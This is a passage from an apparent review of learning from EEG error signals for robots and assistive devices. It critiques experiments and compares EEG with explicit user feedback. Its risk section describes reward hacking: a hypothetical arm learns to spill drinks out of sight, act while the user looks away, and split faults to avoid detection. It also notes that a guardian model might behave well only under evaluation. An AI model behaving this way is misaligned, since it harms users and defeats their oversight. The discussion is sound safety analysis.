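### Turning judgements into an extra reward

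*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback* (Xu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) compared two ways of using EEG from five people to train a program on simple computer games, including a 10-by-10 maze. One method needed a judgement of every move the program made during training, about 2,070 on average. In the other, people watched 20 example games before training began, which took about 506 judgements.

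The team assumed that people usually approve of moves they consider good, but not always. In their model, the chance that a person would choose move *a* in position *s* is

π(*a* | *s*) = exp((*Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*))/α),

where *Q* is how good the person thinks the move is, *V* makes the chances add up to 1, and α sets how much the person's choices vary. If one move has a *Q* of 1, the only alternative has a *Q* of 0 and α is 1, the chances are 73 and 27 percent. The program looked for the values of *Q* that best fitted the decoded judgements. Because the model allows for some inconsistency, a single misread response does not force it to treat a good move as bad.

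From these values the program calculated an extra reward for each move, *r*ₐ, and added it to the game's own reward, *r*ₑ. In training game *n*, the total was

*r*ₑ + 3e^(−*n*/80) *r*ₐ.

The weight of the extra reward starts at 3 and falls to 1.1 after 80 games and 0.02 after 400. The judgements therefore have the most influence early in training, and the effect of any mistakes in them fades. Training was 2.25 times as fast as without EEG. However, as in Akinola and colleagues' method, the game's own reward ultimately determines what the program learns.

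People can't have judged all 2,070 moves live. A session with one game lasted less than 15 minutes, enough for at most 600 moves, so the team must have reused recorded responses. In such a small maze, a program could look up a recorded response to the same move from the same square, and that response would still reflect what a person thought of the move.

To train a decoder for the maze, Xu and colleagues used EEG from an easier game in which a cart catches a falling egg. Labeling EEG from the maze would have required knowing the right moves, which the program was supposed to learn. On the maze, the egg-game decoder had an area under the curve of 0.81, compared with 0.89 for one trained on the maze itself and 0.69 for one trained on a cursor game.

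A model of someone's judgements also reproduces the decoder's systematic errors. In the maze, the decoder recognised 77 percent of errors in which the player moved to a wrong square, but only 72 percent of those in which it stayed still. A model trained on these labels would slightly underestimate how often the person judges standing still to be an error, and it would repeat that bias in its feedback to the robot thousands of times.

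### Dry electrodes and a simulated arm

Most of the experiments so far used electrodes with conductive gel, which take time to prepare. *Combining brain-computer interfaces with deep reinforcement learning for robot training* (Vukelić, Bui and colleagues, 2023) tested whether dry electrodes would work instead. At a Fraunhofer institute in Stuttgart, people watched a simulated arm move a block towards a target behind a wall. An arrow showed the correct direction before each move, but a fifth of the 500 moves went in a different direction.

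Nine people wore a cap with 64 gel electrodes, and seven others wore one with 20 dry electrodes. EEGNet reached an area under the curve of 0.91 with gel electrodes and 0.84 with dry electrodes. It also reached 0.91 with only 16 of the gel electrodes, so having fewer electrodes probably doesn't explain the dry cap's lower score. However, the two caps were tested on different people.

The team then used the dry cap to train the arm, using a method based on that of Akinola and colleagues. Three people each watched 400 moves for calibration and gave 1,000 live judgements. The arm then practised for 8,000 attempts of up to 160 moves each, and stopped using the model of the person's judgements after 125,000 moves. The final score in the table is the success rate, reduced when the arm took a longer route than necessary.

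| Guidance early in training | Decoder's area under the curve | Final score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| None, task reward only | – | 0.23 (0.05–0.41) |
| EEG, first person | 0.77 | 0.59 (0.57–0.61) |
| EEG, second person | 0.65 | 0.33 (0.14–0.54) |
| EEG, third person | 0.53 | 0.60 (0.46–0.69) |

The third person's decoder performed close to chance, yet that person's robot arm did as well as the first person's. Vukelić and colleagues conclude that even a poor decoder can speed up learning. The decoder may also have been better than its measured value of 0.53. The team tested it on only about 60 moves, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.7.

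Alternatively, the content of the feedback may have mattered less than having some feedback. Three other people judged the moves with a keyboard, and the team trained a second model for each person with a random 30 percent of the answers reversed. For two of them, the arm scored slightly higher with the corrupted answers (0.69 against 0.65, and 0.67 against 0.63), while for the third it scored lower (0.48 against 0.62). Any model that moves the arm purposefully, even in a partly wrong direction, may take it to more places than random moves do. The team could have tested this by training a model on completely random answers, but did not.

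### A reward at every step

In 2025, a team at Korea University reported results for a harder task. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, a simulated arm had to pick up a can, carry it past four obstacles and set it down at a goal. The EEG contributed to the reward throughout training instead of only at the start. If *p* is the decoder's estimate of the probability that the person perceived an error, the EEG reward was

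*r* = 1 − *p*,

and the team combined it with the task's rewards for success and penalties for collisions. The follow-up, *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, used a similar task and the formula

*r*_total = *r*_env + α(0.5 − *p*),

where *r*_env is the task's reward and α is the weight of the EEG. Suppose the decoder is fairly sure of an error, with *p* = 0.8. The first formula gives a small reward of 0.2, while the second gives a penalty of 0.3, or 0.09 after weighting with α = 0.3.

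The table shows the success rates in the first experiment, with standard deviations. Training lasted 150,000 steps. The dense reward also gave the arm credit for staying close to a path the researchers had chosen.

| Reward | Success, steps 50,000–100,000 | Success, steps 100,000–150,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse task reward | 0.01 ± 0.05 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| With EEG | 0.17 ± 0.30 | 0.39 ± 0.39 |
| Dense, designed by hand | 0.25 ± 0.41 | 0.54 ± 0.45 |

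In the second experiment, the arm trained for 250,000 steps, and the team varied the weight of the EEG.

| Weight of the EEG (α) | Success |
|---|---|
| None, sparse task reward | 0.22 ± 0.38 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 ± 0.43 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 ± 0.43 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 ± 0.45 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 ± 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 ± 0.32 |

The standard deviation is close to its maximum, which is about 0.48 for a success rate that averages 0.37, so most of the trained arms must have succeeded nearly every time or hardly ever. The paper does not report how many separate training runs each row includes. With five runs per row, the difference between 0.37 and 0.22 would have a standard error of 0.26 and could easily be chance. With 60 runs, one for each combination of 12 people and five random starts, the standard error would be about 0.08 and the difference would be fairly convincing.

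The two papers also differ on which weight works best. In the first, 0.7 worked best of the three weights tested (0.1, 0.4 and 0.7), whereas in the second a weight of 0.5 did worse than no EEG at all. The weights may not be comparable, because the first paper doesn't give the formula for combining the two rewards. The change from 1 − *p* to 0.5 − *p* probably doesn't explain the difference on its own, because it subtracts the same amount from the reward at every step. If all attempts last equally long, that doesn't change which behaviour earns the most.

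Weighting the EEG heavily can do harm because many small rewards add up. Suppose the decoder's average *p* is 0.5 while the arm carries the can and 0.4 while it hovers safely above the table. Over 1,000 steps, hovering earns 10 points more than carrying if α is 0.1, and 50 points more if α is 0.5. If delivering the can earns 25 points, the arm should deliver it when α is 0.1 and hover when α is 0.5. The Korean team similarly suggests that too much EEG made the arm overcautious, and cites its few collisions at α = 0.5. This is weak support, because the arm averaged 1.9 collisions at that weight (standard deviation 15) and 2.5 without EEG (standard deviation 9).

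### Nobody watched the arm

In this example, *p* depends on what the arm is doing. That is doubtful for the Korean experiments, because no one watched the arm while it trained. The team replayed EEG from an older public dataset and used the decoder's output as if it came from someone watching the arm.

Both papers cite *A Feasibility Study for Validating Robot Actions Using EEG-Based Error-Related Potentials* (Ehrlich and Cheng, 2018) as the source of the recordings. In that study, a square appeared to the left, to the right or above, and participants pressed the matching arrow key. A small humanoid robot then turned its head towards the square or, in about 35 percent of trials, in a wrong direction. In a second version, a cursor moved instead of the robot's head. The robot did not carry a can or avoid obstacles.

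The recordings therefore can't show how close anyone thinks an arm should pass to a bottle. They are a doubtful substitute even as a source of general error responses. Ehrlich and Cheng decoded 69 percent of responses correctly for the robot and 91 percent for the cursor, and found that a decoder trained on one did significantly worse on the other. They advise recalibrating a decoder before using it on a new task.

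A program that replays EEG during training has to choose which recording to use after each action of the simulated arm. Neither paper gives a rule for this choice. The first describes feeding "time-aligned epochs" (stretches of EEG) to the decoder, but doesn't explain how the team aligned them with the arm's behaviour. The second states that the recordings were "streamed sequentially", which suggests that the program played them in order. The lead author's master's thesis, *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, also describes the first experiment but doesn't give a rule either.

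The first paper reports that the decoder was typically 70 to 90 percent accurate, including while the arm was training. But the team could have calculated this accuracy from the labels that came with the recordings, in which case it would be the same whatever the simulated arm was doing.

The amount of data is also small for training a robot. Each person saw 500 head turns. If every one of the 150,000 training steps used one of these recordings, each recording was used about 300 times. A live viewer would have needed more than 80 hours to supply that many two-second stretches of EEG. Replaying the recordings avoids this problem in the simulation, but a user at home would still face it.

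### Noise, a programmed rule or a preference

What the results mean depends on how the program chose the recordings.

| How the program chooses a recording | What the reward contains |
|---|---|
| In order, whatever the arm does | Random noise |
| By a programmed rule, such as an error response after a collision | A noisy copy of the rule |
| From a person who judged the same movement | A noisy copy of that person's judgement |

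Suppose a program played a recorded error response whenever the arm came within 5 centimetres of the bottle, and a recorded response to a correct action otherwise. Even with a mediocre decoder, the arm could learn to keep 5 centimetres away, but the programmer would have chosen that distance. Recordings from another person would teach the arm the same distance, though perhaps at a different speed if the decoder worked better or worse for them. Such an experiment would be useful for measuring how much decoding error the learning method tolerates, but it couldn't show whether anyone wanted the arm to keep that distance.

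If the program played the recordings in order, the EEG reward would not favour any action over another. For example, if the decoder gave an average *p* of 0.6 for error recordings and 0.4 for the rest, and 35 percent of the recordings were errors, the average reward of 1 − *p* would be 0.53 for both a perfect delivery and knocking over the bottle.

Random rewards can help a robot learn, so even such a reward could have raised the success rate from 0.00 to 0.39. In *Exploration by Random Reward Perturbation*, Ma, Fu and colleagues (2025) added random numbers with an average of zero to the rewards of simulated robots and gradually shrank those numbers during training. One of the learning programs they tested was Soft Actor-Critic, which the Korean team also used. On a picking task with a sparse reward, Soft Actor-Critic's average score rose from 11 to 48 when the random numbers were added.

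When nearly every reward is zero, a robot can get stuck repeating the same useless behaviour. Random rewards temporarily favour different actions, so the robot tries more of them and is more likely to reach the goal, after which it can learn from the real reward. Ma and colleagues did not examine the Korean experiments, and their random rewards faded during training, whereas the Korean papers describe a fixed weight. Their results show only that a gain over a sparse reward does not prove that a robot learned from the content of the EEG.

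The drop at α = 0.5 doesn't distinguish between the explanations either, because too much noise can drown out the task's reward whether or not the decoder's output is related to the arm's actions.

The first paper also compares the arm's path with an ideal one, and treats a smaller deviation as evidence that the EEG steered the arm towards "human-aligned trajectories". The average deviation was 0.45 with EEG and 0.52 with the sparse reward. But the researchers defined the ideal path in advance, without input from the 12 people whose EEG they used, so a smaller deviation can't show that the arm learned what any of them preferred.

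The Korean team could test the effect of noise by repeating the training with the same decoder outputs in shuffled order. If the arm did equally well, the EEG would have contributed only randomness. If the program matched recordings to the arm's actions by a rule, the team could train the arm on the rule's output instead of the EEG, flipping that output at random as often as the decoder makes errors. If the arm still did as well, that would show it needed only the rule and could learn it despite the errors.

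## How does EEG feedback compare with asking the user?

A device could also ask its user whether it did the right thing. Answering with a button, a wink or a word takes some effort and control over the body. EEG removes the need to answer, but a decoder misreads many of the brain responses.

### Information per judgement

Information theory measures answers in bits. A reliable answer to a yes-or-no question provides 1 bit if both answers are equally likely beforehand. If a decoder is right with probability *p*, for errors and correct actions alike, each response provides

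1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

bits. At 75 percent accuracy, this is 1 − 0.31 − 0.50 = 0.19 bits. A button press after every fifth action would therefore give a device about as much information as EEG after every action.

The device can make up the difference by repeating an action and following the majority of the responses.

| Responses to the same action | Chance that the majority is right |
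|---|---|
| 1 | 75% |
| 3 | 84% |
| 5 | 90% |
| 9 | 95% |
| 19 | 99% |

The device can save some repeats by stopping as soon as one answer is four responses ahead of the other. It then needs about eight responses on average and is right 99 percent of the time, again assuming that the decoder's mistakes are independent.

The gap widens as a device improves. When only 5 percent of actions are wrong, a button press provides 0.29 bits on average and the same decoder provides 0.04. The button press provides so little because the answer is usually predictable. A user can also give more than a yes or no. A five-point rating can provide up to 2.3 bits, and an instruction such as "further from the glass" specifies what the arm should change.

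In Vukelić and colleagues' simulation, the arms that began with people's keyboard answers all scored higher than those that began with EEG. This is only weak evidence that the keyboard was better, because each group had just three people.

### Can EEG show how bad an error was?

EEG would be more informative if the brain's response also showed the size of an error. Iturrate and colleagues reported in *Robot Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based reward signals* (2010) that they could distinguish different levels of robot error from single responses and use them as rewards, but later results are less encouraging.

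Spüler and Niethammer had ten people steer a cursor around falling blocks while the software sometimes turned it 45, 90 or 180 degrees off course. Using EEG to distinguish these angles was only 47.1 to 50.5 percent accurate, no better than chance. However, they could distinguish a turned cursor from a collision with a block about 75 percent of the time. Timing may explain part of this, because players could see a collision coming but not a sudden turn. Knowing the kind of error could still be useful, because a robotic arm should react differently when it doesn't follow the user's command than when the task goes wrong.

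Averaged recordings do show the size of an error. In *Brain‐Computer Interface Training Fosters Perceptual Skills to Detect Errors*, Liu, Iwane and colleagues (2026) rotated the path of a cursor by 3 to 12 degrees while 32 people steered it. The late positive wave grew with the angle, but people also noticed larger rotations more often. The 16 who reported rotations with a button noticed 37 percent of those at 3 degrees and 79 percent of those at 6 degrees. At 6 degrees, the wave averaged 1.5 microvolts when they noticed the rotation and 0.4 when they missed it. The wave may therefore have grown partly because people were more certain that something was wrong. That could explain why Spüler and Niethammer found no difference, since anyone would notice a 45-degree turn.

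Such differences are hard to detect in a single EEG response. In *Slip or fallacy?*, the early negative wave averaged −1.9 microvolts when pianists made small pitch errors and −3.2 when they made large ones. If the noise at one electrode has a standard deviation of 10 microvolts, a decoder using this 1.3-microvolt difference would correctly classify an error as small or large only about 53 percent of the time. Using more electrodes and time points would help, but the difference is small.

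EEG and button presses also seem to pick up much the same errors. *Error awareness as evidence accumulation* reports that people were more likely to press a button to report a mistake when their EEG showed a stronger error signal. This finding and the weak response to missed rotations suggest that EEG will rarely reveal a clear objection that the user could not have reported.

### Agreement with a text

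Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of the chatbots' answers. A rating usually applies to a whole answer and doesn't show which part the reader disliked. *Towards neuroadaptive chatbots* (Gherman and Zander, 2025) tested whether EEG could show how people react to individual words.

Thirteen people read statements one word at a time, and the last word determined the meaning. In one task, the statements were true or false, such as "A baby cat is called a puppy." In the other, participants watched news clips about topics such as racism and women's rights, then read comments written to match or offend their views. The researchers had chosen people with similar views on these topics. Participants pressed a key after each statement to give their opinion, which let the researchers discard statements that didn't have the intended effect.

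| What the decoder had to distinguish | Accuracy in cross-validation | Accuracy on held-out data |
|---|---|---|
| Morally charged and neutral words | 78% | 76% |
| False and true statements | 66% | 62% |
| Moral disagreement and agreement | 49% | 52% |

The decoder could often detect that a word was morally charged, but not whether the reader agreed with the statement. Even the first result is uncertain. The charged words always came last, after a cross on the screen, while the neutral words came earlier, so the decoder may have detected the end of a statement instead. Gherman and Zander acknowledge this difference in position and note that the charged words also carried more of the sentence's meaning.

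EEG detected false statements with 62 percent accuracy, a little better than chance. At that accuracy, each response provides 0.04 bits, so it would take about 24 responses to match one key press. EEG also failed to separate agreement from disagreement, which matters more for a system meant to learn someone's values. The researchers could tell immediately from a key press whether a person agreed.

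### Satisfaction with a picture

*EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, March 2026) describes a system that had more success with people's opinions of pictures. The researchers recorded EEG from ten people as they looked at computer-generated images and rated each one as satisfactory or not. The best decoder, which other researchers had pretrained on a large collection of EEG, predicted these ratings with 81 percent accuracy, compared with 70 percent for EEGNet.

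The team then used the decoder to guide image generators. If it predicts that the viewer is dissatisfied, a language model rewrites the instructions based on the current image and a new image is generated, up to five times. The EEG determines only when to stop, so the language model revises the instructions without any information about what the viewer disliked.

In a test with five people, the share of satisfactory images rose with all seven generators. But the team compared the final images only with the first ones, so the improvement could come from the EEG, the rewriting or having several attempts. The last two columns of the table show the estimated effect of picking alone, assuming that rewriting does not improve the images, every attempt has the same chance of success, and the decoder is right 80 percent of the time.

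| Generator | First image satisfactory | Final image satisfactory | Estimate, picking by EEG | Estimate, picking by button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | 3% | 28% | 10% | 18% |
| Qwen-image-plus | 39% | 80% | 70% | 95% |
| GPT-4o Image | 65% | 92% | 88% | Nearly 100% |

For the weakest generator, the actual improvement was larger than even perfect picking would give, so the rewriting probably accounted for much of it. For the strongest generator, picking by EEG could account for most of the improvement. But picking would be less effective than the estimates suggest, because some instructions are harder to follow than others. In either case, a button would have been a better way to decide when to stop.

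Zhang and colleagues intend the system for people who cannot speak or type, such as some people with ALS. But they trained the decoder on EEG from 2.3 to 0.3 seconds before the viewer pressed a button to give a rating. If someone can't press a button, the computer would have no button press to time this window from. The ten people who supplied the training data were also healthy, and the team reports that performance is limited without calibration for each user.

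### Measuring blood oxygen instead

Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) shines light through the forehead to measure changes in blood oxygen in the brain. It needs only a headband and tolerates movement better than EEG. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025) tested it on 25 people who watched or controlled a simulated robot arm and two video games.

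The team trained programs to estimate from these signals how well the robot or game character was doing. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of cases a program detects with the share of its detections that are correct. The average score was 67 percent when the programs had to distinguish two levels of performance and 46 percent when they had to distinguish three. Guessing would give 50 and 33 percent. For people whose data was not used in training, the two-level scores fell to between 44 and 54 percent. Adding a little data from the new person raised them to between 52 and 57 percent.

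The fNIRS signal also takes 5 to 7 seconds to follow the brain activity, by which time a robot arm may have made several more movements. fNIRS might be better for detecting a user's overall judgement of a long task than their reaction to one movement. The labels were based on how far the robot or character departed from good play, so the results don't show whether the signal reflects a viewer's own preferences.

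### Eyes, muscles and deliberate EEG

Many people who can't use a joystick can still answer with their eyes or a small muscle. Researchers have compared some of these methods with EEG, but they used EEG signals that people produced on purpose, such as by concentrating on one flashing letter. These studies show how well a user could answer a question with each method.

In *Comparison of Four Control Methods for a Five-Choice Assistive Technology*, Halder, Takano and Kansaku (2018) had eleven healthy people choose among five vowels with an eye tracker and three EEG systems. The EEG systems presented the vowels as flashing letters, sounds or vibrations on the fingers. When the one a person was waiting for came, it evoked a positive brain wave, which the computer used to identify the chosen vowel.

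The table also includes two ways of answering yes or no. *Characterizing Computer Access Using a One-Channel EEG Wireless Sensor* describes a camera system that recognises winks. Kim, Han and Im (2018), in *Development of an electrooculogram-based human-computer interface using involuntary eye movement*, played two sounds that circled the listener in opposite directions. Listeners' eyes drifted involuntarily with the sound they attended to, and electrodes near the eyes detected which sound it was. This worked equally well for ten healthy people and two with ALS. The row for error responses assumes one action every two seconds, half of them wrong.

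| Method | Accuracy | Time per answer | Bits per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye tracker, five choices | 100% | 5.1 s | 28.2 |
| Winks seen by a camera, two choices | 95% | 2 s | 21.5 |
| EEG with flashing letters, five choices | 88% | 4.8 s | 20.9 |
| Involuntary eye movements, two choices | 94% | 6 s | 6.7 (calculated) |
| Error response, right or wrong | 75% | 2 s | 5.7 (calculated) |
| EEG with vibrations, five choices | 71% | 18 s | 3.4 |
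| EEG with sounds, five choices | 70% | 19.9 s | 3.3 |

Someone who already wears an EEG cap could give a device more information by deliberately answering its questions than by reacting to its actions. Error responses compare more favorably with EEG systems that don't depend on sight, but most error-response experiments require the user to see the device.

*Characterizing Computer Access Using a One-Channel EEG Wireless Sensor* cites a study in which EEG responses to flickering targets worked about as well as an eye tracker, and better when the targets were small. Eye trackers also require precise eye movements, which some people with ALS gradually lose.

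In *Comparison of eye tracking, electrooculography and an auditory brain-computer interface*, Käthner, Kübler and Halder (2015) tested three systems with a 55-year-old man with ALS who could move little more than his eyes, and those only slowly. He tried an eye tracker, electrodes that picked up his eye movements, and an EEG system in which he counted high or low tones. A choice between two options took 8 seconds with the eye tracker, 12 with the eye-movement electrodes, and 52 with the EEG system when each tone played ten times. The researchers also judged the EEG system the most expensive and the most work for his carers.

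The man found EEG the easiest to use, because it required no precise eye movements, but also the most tiring. He preferred to keep his letter board, on which he chose letters by looking at them and twitching an eyebrow while a carer read them out. He would consider EEG if he lost control of his eyes.

*Auditory Electrooculogram-based Communication System for ALS Patients* (Tonin, Jaramillo-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) describes four people with ALS who could no longer use an eye tracker but learned to form complete sentences through small eye movements that electrodes could still detect. A person who can do this can also tell a robot arm to keep further from a glass, though it may take a while.

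### Faces and voices

People also react visibly to a robot's mistakes without being asked. A camera can record these reactions without the user wearing a cap, though it raises privacy problems too. In *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026), Stiber, Khan and colleagues left a robot to make coffee in a university hallway for about three weeks. Forty-nine people used it. It made 43 errors, some of them programmed, and people reacted to all but one.

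It's harder to tell what a reaction means. The table compares reactions to errors with behaviour during the rest of the visit.

| Behaviour | Share of errors | Share of visits, outside errors |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 60% | 62% |
| Leaning in | 47% | 41% |
| Helping the robot by hand | 44% | 0% |
| Shocked expression | 23% | 3% |
| Grimacing | 21% | 0% |

Smiling was no more common after errors than at other times. Shock and grimacing were more specific to errors, but each followed fewer than a quarter of them. People looked at their phones in 38 percent of the visits. On average, the first visible reaction came 18.8 seconds after the error became noticeable, although the delay varied widely.

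Speech was the most informative reaction. After 58 percent of the errors, people volunteered details such as "I think it didn't press hard enough so it didn't puncture the pod." An error-related potential could not have explained the cause. People volunteered such details after 96 percent of errors when they were in groups but only 15 percent when alone, so a robot that helps one person at home might get much less of this feedback.

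In that study, people coded the videos by hand. Computers do worse, as the results of the *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* competition show (Parreira, Spitale and colleagues, 2026). The competition supplied webcam recordings of people watching videos of robots and humans. One task was to recognise from a viewer's face whether the video showed a failure. In the other, the video stopped before the outcome, and programs had to predict whether the viewer expected it to end badly. This second task is similar to the wine-glass experiments, where people anticipated a bad path.

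The organisers' own programs, which used webcam recordings, had balanced accuracies of 50.4 and 57.2 percent on new people, where guessing gives 50. Nine teams signed up, and three submitted valid programs that beat these results in at least one task. EEG decoders have done better on new people, with the equivalent of roughly 72 to 79 percent in Wyman and Hirshfield's work. But those decoders used EEG from known moments in controlled experiments, while the webcam recordings came from people's homes and other everyday settings. Nobody has shown that EEG would still do better in such settings.

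Facial expressions are also a poor source of feedback from people with weak or paralysed facial muscles, so EEG has a clear advantage over a camera for these users.

### Is implicit feedback effortless and immediate?

*Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* argues that EEG feedback arrives automatically and doesn't interrupt the task.

EEG is much faster than waiting for a visible reaction, but not necessarily faster than a movement. Spüler and Niethammer could detect errors in continuous EEG with a delay of about half a second. But wearers of the elbow orthosis squeezed their ball almost as quickly, and the wine-glass decoder detected a response only after people had let go of the joystick. EEG may therefore save no time for someone who can use a joystick.

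EEG feedback saves the user the effort of answering, but preparing the system also takes effort. The wine-glass decoder was calibrated with about 400 joystick judgements. At 75 percent accuracy, it would need more than 2,000 EEG responses to provide as much information as those judgements did. A carer may also have to fit the cap and wash out the gel.

Watching takes effort too, because the EEG response depends on attention. In the study by Santaniello and colleagues, people rated watching as less demanding than controlling, but some called it boring. That comparison doesn't show that EEG feedback is easier than pressing a button when something goes wrong, since the person has to watch in both cases and EEG removes only the need to press.

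People don't always give explicit feedback. *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* (2025) describes a robot that watched for facial and spoken reactions and asked the user whether everything was going well. One participant had not planned to report a mistake, doubting that the robot could fix it, but did so when asked. The robot detected every error in an assembly task and a packing task. Compared with a version that waited for people to report problems, it detected errors sooner and participants liked it better.

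EEG could prompt questions in the same way. Suppose 20 of 100 actions are wrong, and the decoder correctly classifies 75 percent of the wrong actions and 75 percent of the correct ones. A device that asks after every detected error would ask 35 questions, 15 about real errors and 20 about false alarms. Asking after 35 actions chosen at random would find only 7 errors on average. The user's answers would also stop the false alarms from affecting what the device learns.

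### When EEG is the better choice

For a lasting preference, such as how far a robot arm should stay from a glass, asking the user is usually better than using EEG. The user answers only occasionally, so even a slow way of answering is good enough. For example, a user could look at three paths and choose one by moving an eyebrow.

EEG is more useful when the right action keeps changing and the user would otherwise have to answer every few seconds. It also suits someone whose hands are busy, such as a person walking with crutches in an exoskeleton. It suits someone who already wears an EEG cap to control a device, too, because error responses add a check on each command without requiring the user to give another command.

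The case for EEG feedback is strongest for a person who can't make any reliable movement, or finds every movement exhausting, but can still perceive what the device is doing. Few people meet these conditions. Someone who has lost control of their eyes may be unable to follow a robot arm, so a device they can feel or hear might suit them better. The user would also need a clear error response, which the almost completely paralysed man in Mondini and colleagues' study did not have. Before choosing EEG for such a user, a clinician would have to check that the response is present and that the decoder still works on another day.

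## What are the risks of learning from involuntary brain signals?

A device that learns from error-related potentials (ErrPs) is rewarded when its decoder detects no objection. Usually that means the user had no reason to object. But if the device's actions affect what the user notices, it may, after trying enough of them, find ways to earn the reward without doing the job well.

### Satisfying the signal instead of the user

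Suppose an assistive arm brings drinks to a bedside table. The decoder correctly classifies 80 percent of errors and 80 percent of correct actions, and the arm receives −1 for a detected error and +1 otherwise. The arm can carry the cup slowly in front of the user, or take a quicker, rougher route behind the bed, where the user can't see it. It can also put the cup straight into the user's hand. This never spills anything, but half the time it startles the user, and the decoder responds as it would for an error.

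| Way of delivering | Trips with a spill | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| In view | 10% | 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.48 |
| Behind the bed | 40% | 0.6 |
| Into the hand | 0% | 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0 |

The arm learns to use the route that spills the most and stops using the one that never spills. When the user eventually finds the puddle, the program counts their reaction against whatever the arm is doing at that moment.

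The program can learn to do this without planning to deceive anyone, because it only repeats the actions that bring the most reward. If the arm also had an eye tracker for choosing targets, the program could learn to make the riskiest movements while the user looked elsewhere. It could also split a large fault into small ones, which are harder to notice. In the experiment with rotated cursors, people noticed 79 percent of 6-degree rotations but only 37 percent of 3-degree ones. If the chances are independent, two 3-degree rotations would both go unnoticed 40 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for a single 6-degree rotation.

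Giving no reward for actions the user can't see would help. The route behind the bed would then earn 0, less than the route in view. But in tasks the arm does badly, it would still get more reward by staying out of view. If it spilled 60 percent of the drinks it carried in view, the route in view would average −0.12, less than the 0 it would get behind the bed.

Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) warn that an AI system with access to brain signals might steer its user's moods or choices to improve its own measure of success. This risk is still hypothetical. Their evidence comes from other kinds of AI, which have found unintended ways to meet their objectives. The robots that learned from live ErrPs had little opportunity to do the same, because they chose among a few moves in front of an attentive viewer. The lack of problems in those studies is therefore only weak evidence that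 a robot arm moving freely around a home would be safe.

### Reflexes and considered choices

A user may also react against a movement they have approved. Suppose someone with a stiff elbow agrees that an exoskeleton should stretch it a little further each day. If the discomfort evokes an error response, the exoskeleton will learn to stretch the elbow less, and the therapy will fail.

Donoso (2026), in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that some of the brain's valuation processes need no voluntary action or intent, which gives them "a degree of objectivity and immediacy" that ratings lack. EEG might therefore reveal complaints that people hold back when asked. For example, a user might tell a busy carer that the robot arm is fine while disliking how it moves.

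But an involuntary response may not accurately show what someone values. It may come partly from surprise, and it can't reflect the fact that the elbow will bend further in three months. Bhattacharjee and colleagues rank conscious control above subconscious signals for similar reasons. They imagine a robotic arm for a person with tetraplegia (paralysis affecting all four limbs) that can detect the brain preparing a reach before the person is aware of deciding to move. The system may use this signal to respond more readily to the coming command, but it doesn't move the arm until the person consciously intends the reach.

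These two arguments are compatible. An ErrP may be honest evidence that the stretch hurts, and the wearer can still decide to continue.

### Designs that use the reflex without obeying it

A device could treat temporary and lasting changes differently. A detected error might slow the arm immediately, but the arm would change its usual speed only after the user confirmed the change. If the exoskeleton detected errors during several stretches in a row, it could ask the user whether to stop earlier from now on. Bhattacharjee and colleagues similarly propose periodically comparing the decoded signals with the user's conscious choices, and recalibrating in favour of the conscious choices when they differ.

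Answering a device's questions takes effort. In *Embracing Trustworthy Brain-Agent Collaboration as Paradigm Extension for Intelligent Assistive Technologies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) say that AI assistants that read brain signals should state how confident they are and ask when they are unsure. They acknowledge the objection that constant checking could turn users into supervisors, and that clarifying a misunderstanding is slow for someone who communicates through a brain-computer interface. Asking only about lasting changes would reduce the number of questions.

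The user also needs an off switch that works without the EEG decoder, such as a button, an eye movement or a signal to a carer. The program probably shouldn't treat use of the switch as a penalty, because that would further reinforce behaviour that hides the arm's faults.

Some limits should stay outside the learning program, so that no reward can change them. These could include a maximum speed and force, a minimum distance from the face and, in the example above, a rule that full cups must stay in view. Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose a more flexible safeguard, a "guardian model" that checks each proposed action or data transfer against a set of rules and can block it. Experts would train it by rating its decisions. The researchers acknowledge that a model trained this way might behave well during evaluation but differently in use, a weakness that a fixed speed limit doesn't have.

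Finally, the user should be able to review what the device has learned. For an arm with two settings, like the one in the wine-glass experiments, a screen could show that the arm now passes 12 centimetres from the glass instead of 9 and let the user change it back. A neural network's policy is much harder to summarise, so the device could instead replay typical movements from before and after the learning, including some that the user didn't see.

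### Consent to teaching

A user at home would presumably know that their EEG was teaching the arm, unlike the participants in Zander and colleagues' cursor experiment. But they wouldn't know which reactions the arm had learned from, and the system could treat a reaction to bad news on the telephone as disapproval of the arm's last movement. Users also can't choose to withhold an ErrP as they could a button press. Bhattacharjee and colleagues argue that ordinary consent breaks down here because users can't oversee a process that is hidden, fast and based on probabilities.

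A light could show when the arm is learning, and the user could have a way to pause the learning or discard what the arm learned in the past hour. To discard it, the arm would have to restore its earlier settings as well as delete the recordings, because deleting the recordings alone would leave the changes in place.

People who can't move have the strongest case for using EEG, but withdrawing consent is hardest for them because they can't take off the cap. They need another reliable way to say stop, which they could also use to answer the device's questions. Without one, a carer would have to judge whether they still agree.

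### Probing

*Cognitive and Affective Probing* (Krol, Haselager and Zander, 2020) describes a more active way to learn from the brain, called probing. A computer does something to evoke a brain response, then uses what it learns to choose what to do next. The user doesn't have to take part deliberately.

A robot arm could test how close to a glass its user will let it pass. If the limit is between 2 and 18 centimetres, four well-chosen passes with perfect answers would narrow it to a 1-centimetre range, because each answer halves the range. A decoder that is right 75 percent of the time provides 0.19 bits per response, so it would need at least 21 passes. Some of these would have to be closer than the user likes, because the arm couldn't find the limit without crossing it.

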